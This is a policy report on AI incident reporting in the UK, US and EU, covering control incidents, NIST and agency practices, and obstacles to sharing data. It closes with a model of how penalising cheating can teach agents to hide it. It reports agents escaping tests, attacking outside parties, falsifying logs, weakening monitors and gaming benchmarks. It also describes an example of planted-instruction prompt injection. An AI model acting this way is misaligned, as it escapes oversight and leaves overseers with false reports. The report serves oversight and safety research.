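On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their new models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. According to Kelly, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies". So when the institute announced on 1 October that it was ready to resume testing, it reportedly could not obtain some of the models it would most have wanted.

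The institute regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted. Only new legislation could let it compel a developer to share a model.

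They propose making the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing companies become trusted suppliers, and suggest that its free evaluation software, Inspect, could serve as a common standard. They also want it to do more research on problems such as tracing agents' actions. This would give the institute useful work even when developers withhold their models, but it would not show the government what an unreleased model can do.

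September's events provide a simple argument for making testing compulsory. A voluntary arrangement briefly failed because a third party asked the developers not to honour it. If testing protects the British public, it should not depend on whether the White House agrees.

But a British law might not have solved that problem. It could require a test before a model goes on sale in the UK, but an American company facing a contrary request from its own government might delay the British launch, leaving Britain with neither the model nor the test results. The threat of losing British customers might persuade some companies to cooperate, though it would do little about a model that a company uses only internally or offers only to selected American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

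Compulsion could also lead to narrower access. Lawmakers can require a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to require the weekly meetings and shared drafts of safeguards that led to OpenAI's repairs in 2025. After July, any such law would also have to regulate the institute. A developer could reasonably object to handing over a model with its filters off to a tester that had failed to contain one, unless an independent party had checked the tester's security.

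The institute has not asked for such powers in its own proposals on industry practice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on the day of Narayan's speech, says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI wants to work with companies to develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. The proposals follow the prime minister's commitment on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems.

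Ministers sounded readier to legislate, but mainly about incidents. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system if they could not control its risks. The government would use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the government would amend the bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and to ensure that serious incidents could be properly reviewed. The Cabinet Office was more cautious, writing that the government would "explore" stronger provisions and work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them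 out.

As of 12 October, the government had announced plans for reporting rules, but that package included no plan to make developers submit models for testing. The government had also asked the institute and the NCSC to work out how the country should respond to incidents involving agents, which gives the institute a role in handling incidents as well as in testing.

Muncaster also quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who thinks the success of compulsory reporting will depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident". She adds that it must come with monitoring of agents as they run, because companies have often discovered incidents long afterwards. The institute's experience supports the need for monitoring, since it acted within an hour of getting an alert but had gone up to three days without one.

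Her first point also applies to the institute. Its agents targeted the maintainer of an open-source project and other individuals, not a hospital or a power company. If the final rules cover only operators of essential services, they might not apply to a repeat of the July incident, and the public would again depend on the institute to report itself voluntarily.

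## The US government sets up incident reporting, September to December 2026

The Trump administration also addressed AI incidents that autumn, but through voluntary agreements and guidance rather than a bill. It obtained a pledge from AI companies, demanded that they report incidents immediately, and then put an official in charge of designing a way to report them. By early December it had created no general legal duty to report.

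### A pledge, a demand and two deadlines

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump has called it "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

After Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications with the State Department, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force issued a statement that sounded much more like an order. It told developers to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Gold described this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

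The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, got the job of designing the reporting process, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. According to a White House account that Stan cites, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

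The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, and Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What it asks of companies | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | White House Accord | Voluntary commitments, including safety teams and outside audits | None directly |
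| October | Task force's demand | Report incidents immediately and repair any harm | No general federal duty behind it |
| 15 October | Reporting process under Michael | Early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | Still being designed |
| 16 October | Key Practices from three agencies | Ten practices for preventing and handling incidents | Voluntary |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the Accord | Safety teams and auditors by 31 December; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary agreement with six companies |

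The task force's demand did not create a general federal reporting duty. Merken and Scarcella had found in September that no such duty existed, and on 30 November Fischer and Presta wrote that companies still decided how, when and what to report. A developer that ignored the task force would have been more likely to anger the administration than to be fined. That risk may persuade a company that sells to the government, but only while the administration cares about the subject.

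The promises could still gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might pursue a developer that advertised outside audits and never held them. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders. The details of Michael's voluntary process also matter because it could partly replace the state reports if California and New York accepted it as a federal equivalent.

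The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Until those standards are issued, an auditor could check a company only against existing law, other published standards or the company's own promises. The companies also choose and presumably pay the auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the contract a reason to be lenient.

Michael's task is also very broad. UK testers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they examined, so if a developer reported every successful jailbreak, officials could easily miss its warnings about agents breaking into other companies. The process will therefore need a reporting threshold low enough that officials hear about more than disasters, unlike in California, but high enough that they are likely to notice the reports that matter.

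An incident system should also do more than give early warning. GovAI argues that current rules do not reliably ensure an independent investigation of an incident, and that even the EU's reporting rules do not require one. Officials in Washington would have learned from a prompt report that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, but METR had to investigate to explain why.

### NIST's categories before the summer

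The government's AI Action Plan had asked NIST to make sure that the standards and equipment of incident response teams covered AI. On 14 May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents.

At the workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories of incident. In "AI under attack", an outsider compromises the AI system, for example by stealing a model or poisoning its training data. In "misuse or malfunction", the AI system causes harm, either because somebody uses it for a crime or because it fails. The paper's examples of the second category ranged from help with a biological weapon to a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions.

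NIST planned separate guidance for each category. For misuse and malfunction, it intended to focus on harm to national security and public safety. A hiring tool that rejected qualified women would therefore get less attention, although it could be an incident under the OECD's definition. This focus is reasonable for a body mainly concerned with security and standards, but a federal record built on those priorities would not replace the public databases.

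An agent that gets out of a test without hurting anyone does not clearly fit either category, because no outsider has attacked the system and the system has not caused harm. The messages that OpenAI's agents began leaving one another that same month, for example, would have been hard to classify.

NIST published the workshop's findings that autumn as Internal Report 8621. In the summary, NIST lists remaining work, including updating its standard guide to cyber incident response (SP 800-61) and helping model developers prepare for incidents. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services had argued for much the same thing in May. In the abstract of his talk (NIST, 2026), he called the existing response cycle proven but wrote that every phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent.

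The report also calls for clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling agent from a software firm, which built it on a developer's model, and the agent cancels 200 appointments without being asked. The hospital knows who was affected, the software firm knows which tools the agent had, and the developer knows how the model was trained. None of them could fully explain the incident alone, and each might reasonably expect another to report it.

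### What a control incident is

By October the government had a better category for the summer's events. On 16 October, the US center, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" by three conditions:

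- One or more agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an attacker instructed them to do so.
- The actions breach a limit, stated or implied, that the operator set to define the task or to keep humans in control.

The actions need not cause harm or affect anyone outside the organisation. Implied limits count as well as stated ones. Otherwise the conditions would miss cases like that of the UK institute, which had never told its agents to leave outsiders alone but plainly did not mean them to send harmful code to strangers.

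A "control near miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of becoming one. In industrial safety, a near miss is an event that almost causes harm. If an agent breaks out of a test and is stopped before it does any damage, Wei and Heim would call that a near miss because it almost caused harm. The three agencies would call it a control incident, and would use "control near miss" for a case where the agent could easily have broken out but did not. A database that merged reports from both traditions without reconciling the definitions would put the same event in two categories.

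A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident, which US law defines broadly as an event that endangers an information system or breaks security rules. An AI system causes a control incident, while the target of a cybersecurity incident is a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But Hoefer notes that the State Department said the visa applications never compromised its systems, so that case looks like only a control incident.

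Three invented cases show where the boundaries lie:

- **A real payment.** A company asks an agent to test its payment software with a practice account. The practice account fails, so the agent pays a real supplier $3,000 from a live one. This is a control incident, because nobody told the agent to spend real money. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among the control incidents that can happen outside the cyber domain.
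- **A planted instruction.** An agent reads a web page on which a criminal has hidden an instruction, and it sends the criminal a list of customers. This is a cybersecurity incident. It is not primarily a control incident, because the agencies treat an action that an attacker prompted as instructed.
- **An open door.** After a hacking test ends, staff discover that a faulty setting had left the agent connected to the internet throughout. The agent never used the connection. This is a near miss, since a capable agent could foreseeably have found it. Wei and Heim would probably call the faulty setting a hazard.

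When a company first finds that an agent has sent out its customer list, it may not know whether the agent acted on its own or followed an instruction someone had planted. If its reporting duties depended on the answer, it could spend weeks investigating before it told anyone. A reporting process should therefore accept a report before the company has classified the event.

In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) described control incidents more narrowly than the joint definition does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The joint definition would cover an agent that switched off its own monitoring in a sealed laboratory, but a manager who had read only the press release might conclude that nothing reportable had happened.

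Companies will also disagree about which actions are "significant". Each organisation should set its own indicators and severity scores under the guidance, which lists severity scoring as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, one developer might count 50 incidents in a year and another five, even if their agents behaved equally badly.

### The ten practices

The practices follow five stages of managing an incident. Most of them correspond to something that went wrong, or right, in 2026:

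| Stage | Practice | A relevant event in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | The UK institute left its cyber ranges connected to the internet |
| Prepare | 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond | OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | The UK institute's agents misbehaved for up to three days before an alert |
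| Detect | 4. Check and secure the monitors | OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence | METR's data on the Hugging Face breach had gaps |
| Respond | 6. Limit and shut down the activity | The UK institute ended every run within an hour of the alert |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day |
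| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after documenting it |
| Report | 9. Notify the government | OpenAI notified the EU AI Office about Hugging Face |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Google disclosed its model's break-ins only after a newspaper asked |

The advice on technical controls is the most concrete. Each agent should have only the access its task requires. Any network connection should go through a monitored gateway and, where possible, reach only approved addresses. Operators should discard each test environment after one use and restrict the channels agents can use to communicate with one another. The last two measures would have made it much harder for OpenAI's agents to leave messages for later agents.

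The agencies also want operators to tell agents clearly what is out of bounds, but not to rely on agents obeying. They advise operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the operators' security, which is a significant change from treating an escape as a freak event. The UK institute adopted the same assumption after its own incident. It is the only sensible assumption when a model can make thousands of attempts and needs to find just one mistake.

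One item warns operators to watch for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without supervision. An agent that did so could keep working after the operator had shut down the original. None of the known incidents of 2026 went that far.

The practices also include having both people and AI systems red-team the controls before anyone relies on them. The agencies add that AI systems should do this only where an action outside the task could not harm critical systems. They also leave the question of how to safely red-team controls on critical systems for future work.

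Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for AI test environments. The document also recommends that operators work with independent auditors and evaluators. It is meant for anyone who evaluates highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, so it should apply to government testers too. The US center therefore helped write guidance for some of its own tests, and it would be useful to know whether an outsider will check that the center follows it.

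### Evidence, victims and notification

Operators can use the definition of a control incident to decide what evidence to keep. To decide whether an agent's action was uninstructed, an investigator needs the operator's instructions and everything the agent read, including web pages and messages from other agents. To decide whether the action breached a limit, the investigator needs records of the agent's actions and the limits in force at the time. A log of actions alone would show that the agent had sent out the customer list, but not whether an attacker had asked for it.

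Operators should also store those records where the agents cannot change them, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs. Companies will be tempted to delete records early, because keeping them all is expensive when thousands of agents run for days, and because they may contain private data or working attacks. But Anthropic was able to find a January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts.

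The guidance lists affected parties, the government and the public as the audiences for a report. The victim of a break-in needs technical details within hours so that it can fix the vulnerability, while the public can wait for a fuller account that does not help other attackers. Companies often delay all notices until they can give everyone a complete account, as OpenAI did with Australia. If a company treated the three notices as separate tasks, it could send the most urgent one first.

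Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism seems fair in one respect, because the guidance is mainly for the organisation running the agent, which has the logs and can decide when to contact victims.

But the guidance does help victims somewhat, by asking operators to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents and affected parties can send information. Such a channel might have led Hugging Face and OpenAI to compare records sooner, but it is less useful to a victim that does not know whose agent attacked it. That victim would need a central body that could compare its evidence with developers' reports, and a law or contract if it wanted compensation.

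Notifying the government will not by itself help other developers avoid the same mistake. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides from the May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority, from information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions. Michael's process appears to be mainly a reporting system. If OpenAI had used it in early July to report that agents were misusing a shared software service, Anthropic and Google would have benefited only if someone in the government had passed the warning on.

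### The US center and the White House

The US center is well placed to use such reports because its staff already test models and could try to reproduce what went wrong. Its position within the government is less reassuring, because its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), the Associated Press story of 8 November about that request, describes the center as an independent division of the Commerce Department.

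The request is not evidence that anyone altered a test result. The center was never independent the way a court is, since the Commerce Department answers to the president and had already changed the center's name and priorities. The White House also has a good reason to want fast information about dangerous models, since a department's usual channels could delay an urgent warning, such as one about an agent attacking a power company.

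The informality is more worrying than the contact itself. A formal reporting line leaves documents that Congress or an inspector can examine later, but a conversation may leave none. If a test report came out late or without its most embarrassing finding, outsiders could not easily tell whether the center's scientists or a political official had made that decision.

Receiving incident reports would increase the risk. Suppose the center tests a model in March and finds nothing serious, and in May the developer reports that the model has broken out of a test. The center's staff could learn a lot from that report about what their test missed. But the report would also show that the government had overlooked a dangerous model, perhaps one the White House had publicly praised, so both the center and the White House would have a reason to downplay the report.

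Developers would also have to consider who might read their reports. An engineer may be willing to describe a near miss frankly to a technical tester, but the company's lawyers are likely to be more cautious if it could also reach the task force that threatened companies in October, or officials who decide on contracts and exports. That caution would matter most for near misses, because often only the company can reveal them.

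Separating the testers from the people who receive reports would reduce these conflicts, but it would also lose much of the benefit of having both in one place. It would be better to let the testers see the reports and have career staff, rather than political appointees, decide what the center concludes and when it publishes. The center could also keep a written record of its contacts with the White House. These safeguards would require few resources, but an administration could probably ignore them.

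It is still unclear whether the center will receive incident reports. Michael works in the Department of War and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, so the reports might go mainly to defence and intelligence officials. Those officials could protect secret details better than a standards agency could, but they would probably share less with researchers, other developers and institutes abroad.

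### A channel with China

Some incidents will cross borders, as the Medicare breach did, and a rival country could take a mistake for an attack. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. It remained unclear how the channel would work, including which incidents it would cover and how quickly each side would have to respond.

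If an American company's agent escaped a test and disrupted a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials would want to know whether the US government had ordered it. A message explaining that this was a control incident and that nobody had instructed the agent to do it could prevent retaliation, but a government that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same message. The agent's full transcripts might settle the question, but the developer would be reluctant to give them to China because they could reveal the developer's methods and a working attack.

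The channel's speed would also depend on how quickly the developer reported an incident. If an intrusion in China took as long to come to light as the Medicare breach did, Chinese investigators might trace the attack to an American company long before anyone in Washington knew about it.

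## Why incident data are not shared, and the remedies proposed

An American developer would hesitate to give an agent's transcripts to China, and it has many of the same reasons not to give them to competitors, researchers or its own government. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that he always meant the AI Incident Database to be one of many linked collections, with companies and governments contributing their own records. Few of them contribute records eight years after he started work on the database.

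Sharing an incident publicly can quickly help developers find others, because it shows them what to look for. Matias and Zhang note that soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

### Lawsuits and penalties

McGregor thinks companies withhold incident data mainly for legal reasons. Someone who sues over a defective product has to show that it caused harm, and an incident record describes harm in writing. American courts let the person suing demand relevant internal documents, a process called discovery. An engineer's frank note that the team had known about a fault since May helps prevent a repeat, but it could also lose the company the case. Hoefer adds that a regulator or prosecutor could use the same note to establish what the company knew and when.

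This risk grew in 2026. In March a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome. OpenAI also faced a growing number of product liability suits.

According to McGregor, many companies instead collect "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports, without using the words "harm" or "incident". He suggests that company lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That would improve the company's own products, but other developers would learn nothing from it.

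The usual proposal for getting incident reports out of companies is a safe harbor, a promise not to punish anyone who reports in good faith, within stated limits. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

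The EU could offer a weaker version without amending the AI Act. Under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* proposes that the AI Office also announce that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them.

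LawAI's main evidence that such encouragement is needed is an incident that OpenAI did not report to the AI Office. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks OpenAI may not have reported the incident partly because it is unclear what the reporting duty covers. A company that is unsure whether it must report is more likely to do so if reporting cannot hurt it.

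### The case against immunity

Liability compensates victims and gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls liability the "stick" and immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure the "carrot". Granting this immunity can make liability less effective.

Suppose a $1 million precaution would cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 10% to 5%. A company liable for the full amount would save $2.5 million on average, so the precaution is worth buying. If reporting the accident reduced that liability by 80%, the average saving would be only $500,000, and the company would do better to skip the precaution and report any accident that happened.

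US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a "liability shield" for AI companies in September. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face breach. He said the companies were warning of a 10% chance of catastrophe while asking the government to take over their liability, which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

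Bessent's objection is strong against immunity for the harm itself, but weaker against a safe harbor that covers only the report. A law could stop victims from using the report in court but still let them sue using logs and testimony. The company in the example would then still face nearly the whole $50 million, and would still buy the precaution. The administration has since moved towards a limited form of protection. In November, its task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This need not contradict Bessent, because regulatory penalties are separate from victims' lawsuits.

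### Trade secrets and contracts

An account of what went wrong in training can reveal how a company trains its models, or what an unreleased model can do. A testing firm or business customer that saw the failure may also have agreed by contract to keep it confidential.

Details of an incident can stay secret even after a company reports it. According to CalMatters, when California's emergency office passes incident reports to legislators and the governor, the reports may omit whatever the company calls a trade secret. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors.

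The largest developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) says that details of the agreement's use are unclear.

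*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that participants agree in advance on what they will share and what they will keep private, and that they keep safety discussions separate from commercial ones. The agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important priority for AI security. Three contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and could gain from some of the agenda's other proposals.

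Insurers could also collect incident data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that an insurer that covers many AI companies could get detailed records from each and combine those records with decades of claims from similar risks. But an insurer that knows more than its rivals can set better prices, so it would have its own reason to keep the pooled data private.

### Details that help attackers

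Some incident reports would be dangerous to publish. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, notes that even a software repair can guide attackers to the flaw it fixes. AI adds a further difficulty because the models can read what people publish. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had studied their benchmark's paper and code to work out how it would score them. Hochberg therefore wants reports to leave out details about monitors that would help a model evade them.

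Classified information is also hard to share. Intelligence officials may know that a foreign state is trying to steal a model's weights, but they cannot show secret evidence to engineers who lack security clearance. Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments clear some of the developers' staff and send everyone else versions with the classified details removed. They also warn that a shared incident database would be a valuable target and need strong security.

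The most useful lessons are often harmless to publish. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the recent testing failures came from faulty test environments, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. If so, a public report can include advice for other testers, such as closing an internet connection or checking that a task is solvable, without describing an attack. The working details can be shared only with people who need them to make repairs, as Canada's institute has proposed for test results.

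### Competition law

Competition (antitrust) law can also discourage sharing. If two developers exchange information about a dangerous behaviour and both postpone their next models, a competition authority could suspect them of agreeing to restrict supply, even if they acted purely for safety.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats and defences for security purposes. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends a similar exemption for AI safety, and cites a draft that the Law Reform Institute had prepared by May 2025. The exemption would cover only sharing in good faith to reduce risk, so agreements on prices would remain illegal.

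The existing exemption might cover a report that an agent had broken into another company's computers, but it is harder to apply to a report that a model had deceived its testers without attacking anything. Such protection may also lapse. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned in September that the 2015 law's liability protections would expire at the end of that month unless Congress acted.

In the meantime, developers can report separately to an institute, much as Avin and colleagues suggested for red-teaming. The institute can then share the lesson without revealing the company's name or release plans.

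### Personal data

An agent's log can contain emails, medical questions and customer records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists such personal and confidential information among the barriers to investigation, along with data protection law, which can make storing and sharing full records risky. Many developers also keep logs only briefly or not at all.

Protecting privacy can therefore conflict with investigating incidents. If a company deletes logs after 30 days and discovers an incident later, nobody can reconstruct what happened. In the Philadelphia case, the discovery came at least 65 days after the incident. Keeping every conversation for years would solve that problem but expose far more people if someone stole the logs.

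A reasonable compromise is to keep ordinary logs for a limited time and preserve the relevant ones when an alert occurs. LawAI recommends that California make developers keep evidence of an incident for five years. Investigators could examine the full logs at the company's offices, as METR did at OpenAI, and put only a summary in the shared database. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls anonymising and pooling the data an "eminently solvable engineering problem". That is probably right for users' names, but the developer's identity is probably harder to hide.

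### Reports that stop at the border

An official who receives a report may have no legal power to send it abroad. The EU is better placed than most to do so, because Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows it to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements. LawAI sees this as a way for EU officials to inform their American counterparts. But the UK institute and the US center are not regulators, so it is doubtful whether the article would let the AI Office send them a report directly.

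California's law lets officials share incident reports with the federal government. But LawAI notes that it does not let them warn other developers exposed to the same failure, and only arguably lets them inform other states. LawAI recommends letting officials alert those developers confidentially and exchange information with states that offer equal confidentiality. These changes could be adopted, because an executive order directs California officials to recommend amendments to the law, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers the Hugging Face breach.

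Where no law addresses the sharing of incident data, an institute can sometimes rely on the developer's consent. Before a test begins, it could ask the developer for permission to pass a summary of any incident to named institutes abroad. The developer could refuse, but it would have to decide before the test had produced anything it might want to hide.

### Definitions and merged records

Sharing also fails when people do not know what to send. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years later, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

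McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, because governments already know how to collect security data and companies object less to sharing it. He wants the records labeled as security incidents so that nobody mistakes them for a full account of AI harms. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of terms and open a path to federal reporting. Starting with security is practical, but it would leave out cases such as the visa applications, which compromised no system.

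People who agree that an event belongs in a database may still count it differently. Suppose an analyst merges four sources on the UK institute's July incident. AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* lists one incident, number 1633, beginning on 26 July. The institute counts 19 actions in 10 runs from 25 to 28 July. Suppose also that Anthropic submits 17 records and OpenAI submits 2, one for each action.

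If the analyst enters the institute's 19 actions separately and adds up the rows, the total is 1 + 19 + 17 + 2 = 39 for one event. Software that matches records by start date would miss the database's entry because its start date is a day late. The choice of unit also changes the failure rate. Ten of 122 runs went wrong, or 8.2%, but dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives 15.6%, which overstates the share of bad runs because some runs contained several actions.

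A short common record would prevent most of these mistakes. One possible version has eight fields:

| Field | Entry for the UK incident | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One number for the event, with sub-numbers for the 10 runs and 19 actions | Counting one event many times |
| System and version | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with cyber filters off | Blaming the version that ordinary customers use |
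| Setting | Cyber tests with internet access, 122 runs | Confusing tests with ordinary use, or a count with a rate |
| Actions | 19 unsanctioned actions, 25–28 July, described in general terms | Mismatched dates, and different failures under one label |
| Harm | None found; narrowly avoided in several cases | Losing near misses or counting them as injuries |
| Cause | Open internet access, no live monitoring, some faulty instructions | Repairing the wrong thing |
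| Source | The institute, which ran the tests | Treating copies of one account as independent confirmation |
| Sharing level | Summary public; working details for affected parties and trusted bodies | Leaking an attack, or withholding everything because one part is secret |

The identifier matters most for merging. If all four sources used it, the analyst could recognise the overlap without comparing dates or descriptions. But someone would have to issue the identifiers and decide when two reports concern the same event.

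### When a fix hides the problem

The eight fields do not record whether the developer fixed the fault. In a paper published in November 2026, Hochberg explains that penalising a model for misbehaviour during training may only teach it to hide the misbehaviour, so a developer might sincerely report a fix that had not worked.

In his mathematical model, an agent in training attempts a series of tasks, a share *q* of which it cannot solve honestly. On each task, the agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and conceal it, or report that the task is impossible. It earns a reward of 1 for completing a task, whether honestly or by cheating. Honest work on a solvable task subtracts *e* from its payoff, any cheating subtracts *k*, and concealment subtracts a further *c*. A monitor detects open cheating with probability *D* and concealed cheating with a lower probability, *d*.

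Training makes the agent repeat whatever pays best. Hochberg represents this with the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which an action with frequency *y* and payoff *u* spreads according to

d*y*/d*t* = *s*λ*y*(*u* − *ū*)

Here *ū* is the average payoff of all the agent's actions, *s* is the speed of learning and λ is the share of tasks of that kind. The agent eventually favors the action with the highest payoff, provided it tries that action at least occasionally.

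The developer discovers the cheating and can respond in three ways. Patch A penalizes the agent by withholding the reward when the monitor catches it. Patch B removes the reward for all cheating, for example by repairing the flaw that made cheating possible. Patch C combines Patch A's penalty with a reward *r* for correctly reporting an impossible task.

Under Patch A, open cheating pays 1 − *D* − *k* and concealed cheating pays 1 − *d* − *c* − *k*. Concealment is therefore the better way to cheat whenever

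*D* − *d* > *c*

On a task that the agent knows is impossible, honest work earns nothing. If concealment is the better way to cheat, the penalty stops cheating there only if concealed cheating pays less than nothing, which requires

*d* > 1 − *c* − *k*

Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. Let *D* be 0.9, *d* 0.2, *e* 0.2, and *c* and *k* 0.05 each. The payoffs are then:

| Action | Before the patch | A: penalty | B: no reward for cheating | C: penalty, and *r* = 0.8 |
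|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, task known to be solvable | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Honest work, task known to be impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Reporting a task known to be impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Before the patch, the agent cheats openly on everything. With the penalty, it works honestly on solvable tasks, since 0.80 is higher than 0.70, but switches to concealed cheating on impossible ones. To prevent that, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating instead of 20%.

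Often the agent is unsure whether a task is solvable. If it puts the probability that the task is impossible at *w*, honest work pays (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*) on average. Writing *u* for the payoff of concealed cheating, the agent conceals when

*w* > 1 − *u*/(1 − *e*)

In the example the threshold is 12.5%, so the agent would also cheat on many tasks that it could have solved.

The change may take a long time to appear. On impossible tasks, concealed cheating takes ln(*R*)/[*sq*(*D* − *d* − *c*)] to overtake open cheating, where *R* is the ratio of open to concealed cheating when the patch began. This takes three times as long when *R* is 1,000 as when it is 10. Meanwhile, the monitor raises fewer alarms, and the patch seems to be working.

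A harsher penalty can deter concealment only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work. Suppose the agent also loses a fine *φ* whenever the monitor flags it, and the monitor wrongly flags honest work at a rate *f*. Deterring concealment on impossible tasks then requires *φ*(*d* − *f*) > *u*. With no false alarms, the fine in the example would have to exceed 3.5 times the reward.

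Patch B avoids the problem because concealment no longer earns anything, but developers can repair only the flaws they find. Patch C can work too. If the developer checks a share *σ* of the reports and pays nothing for false ones, reporting beats concealed cheating when

*r*[1 − *σ*(1 − *w*)] > *u*

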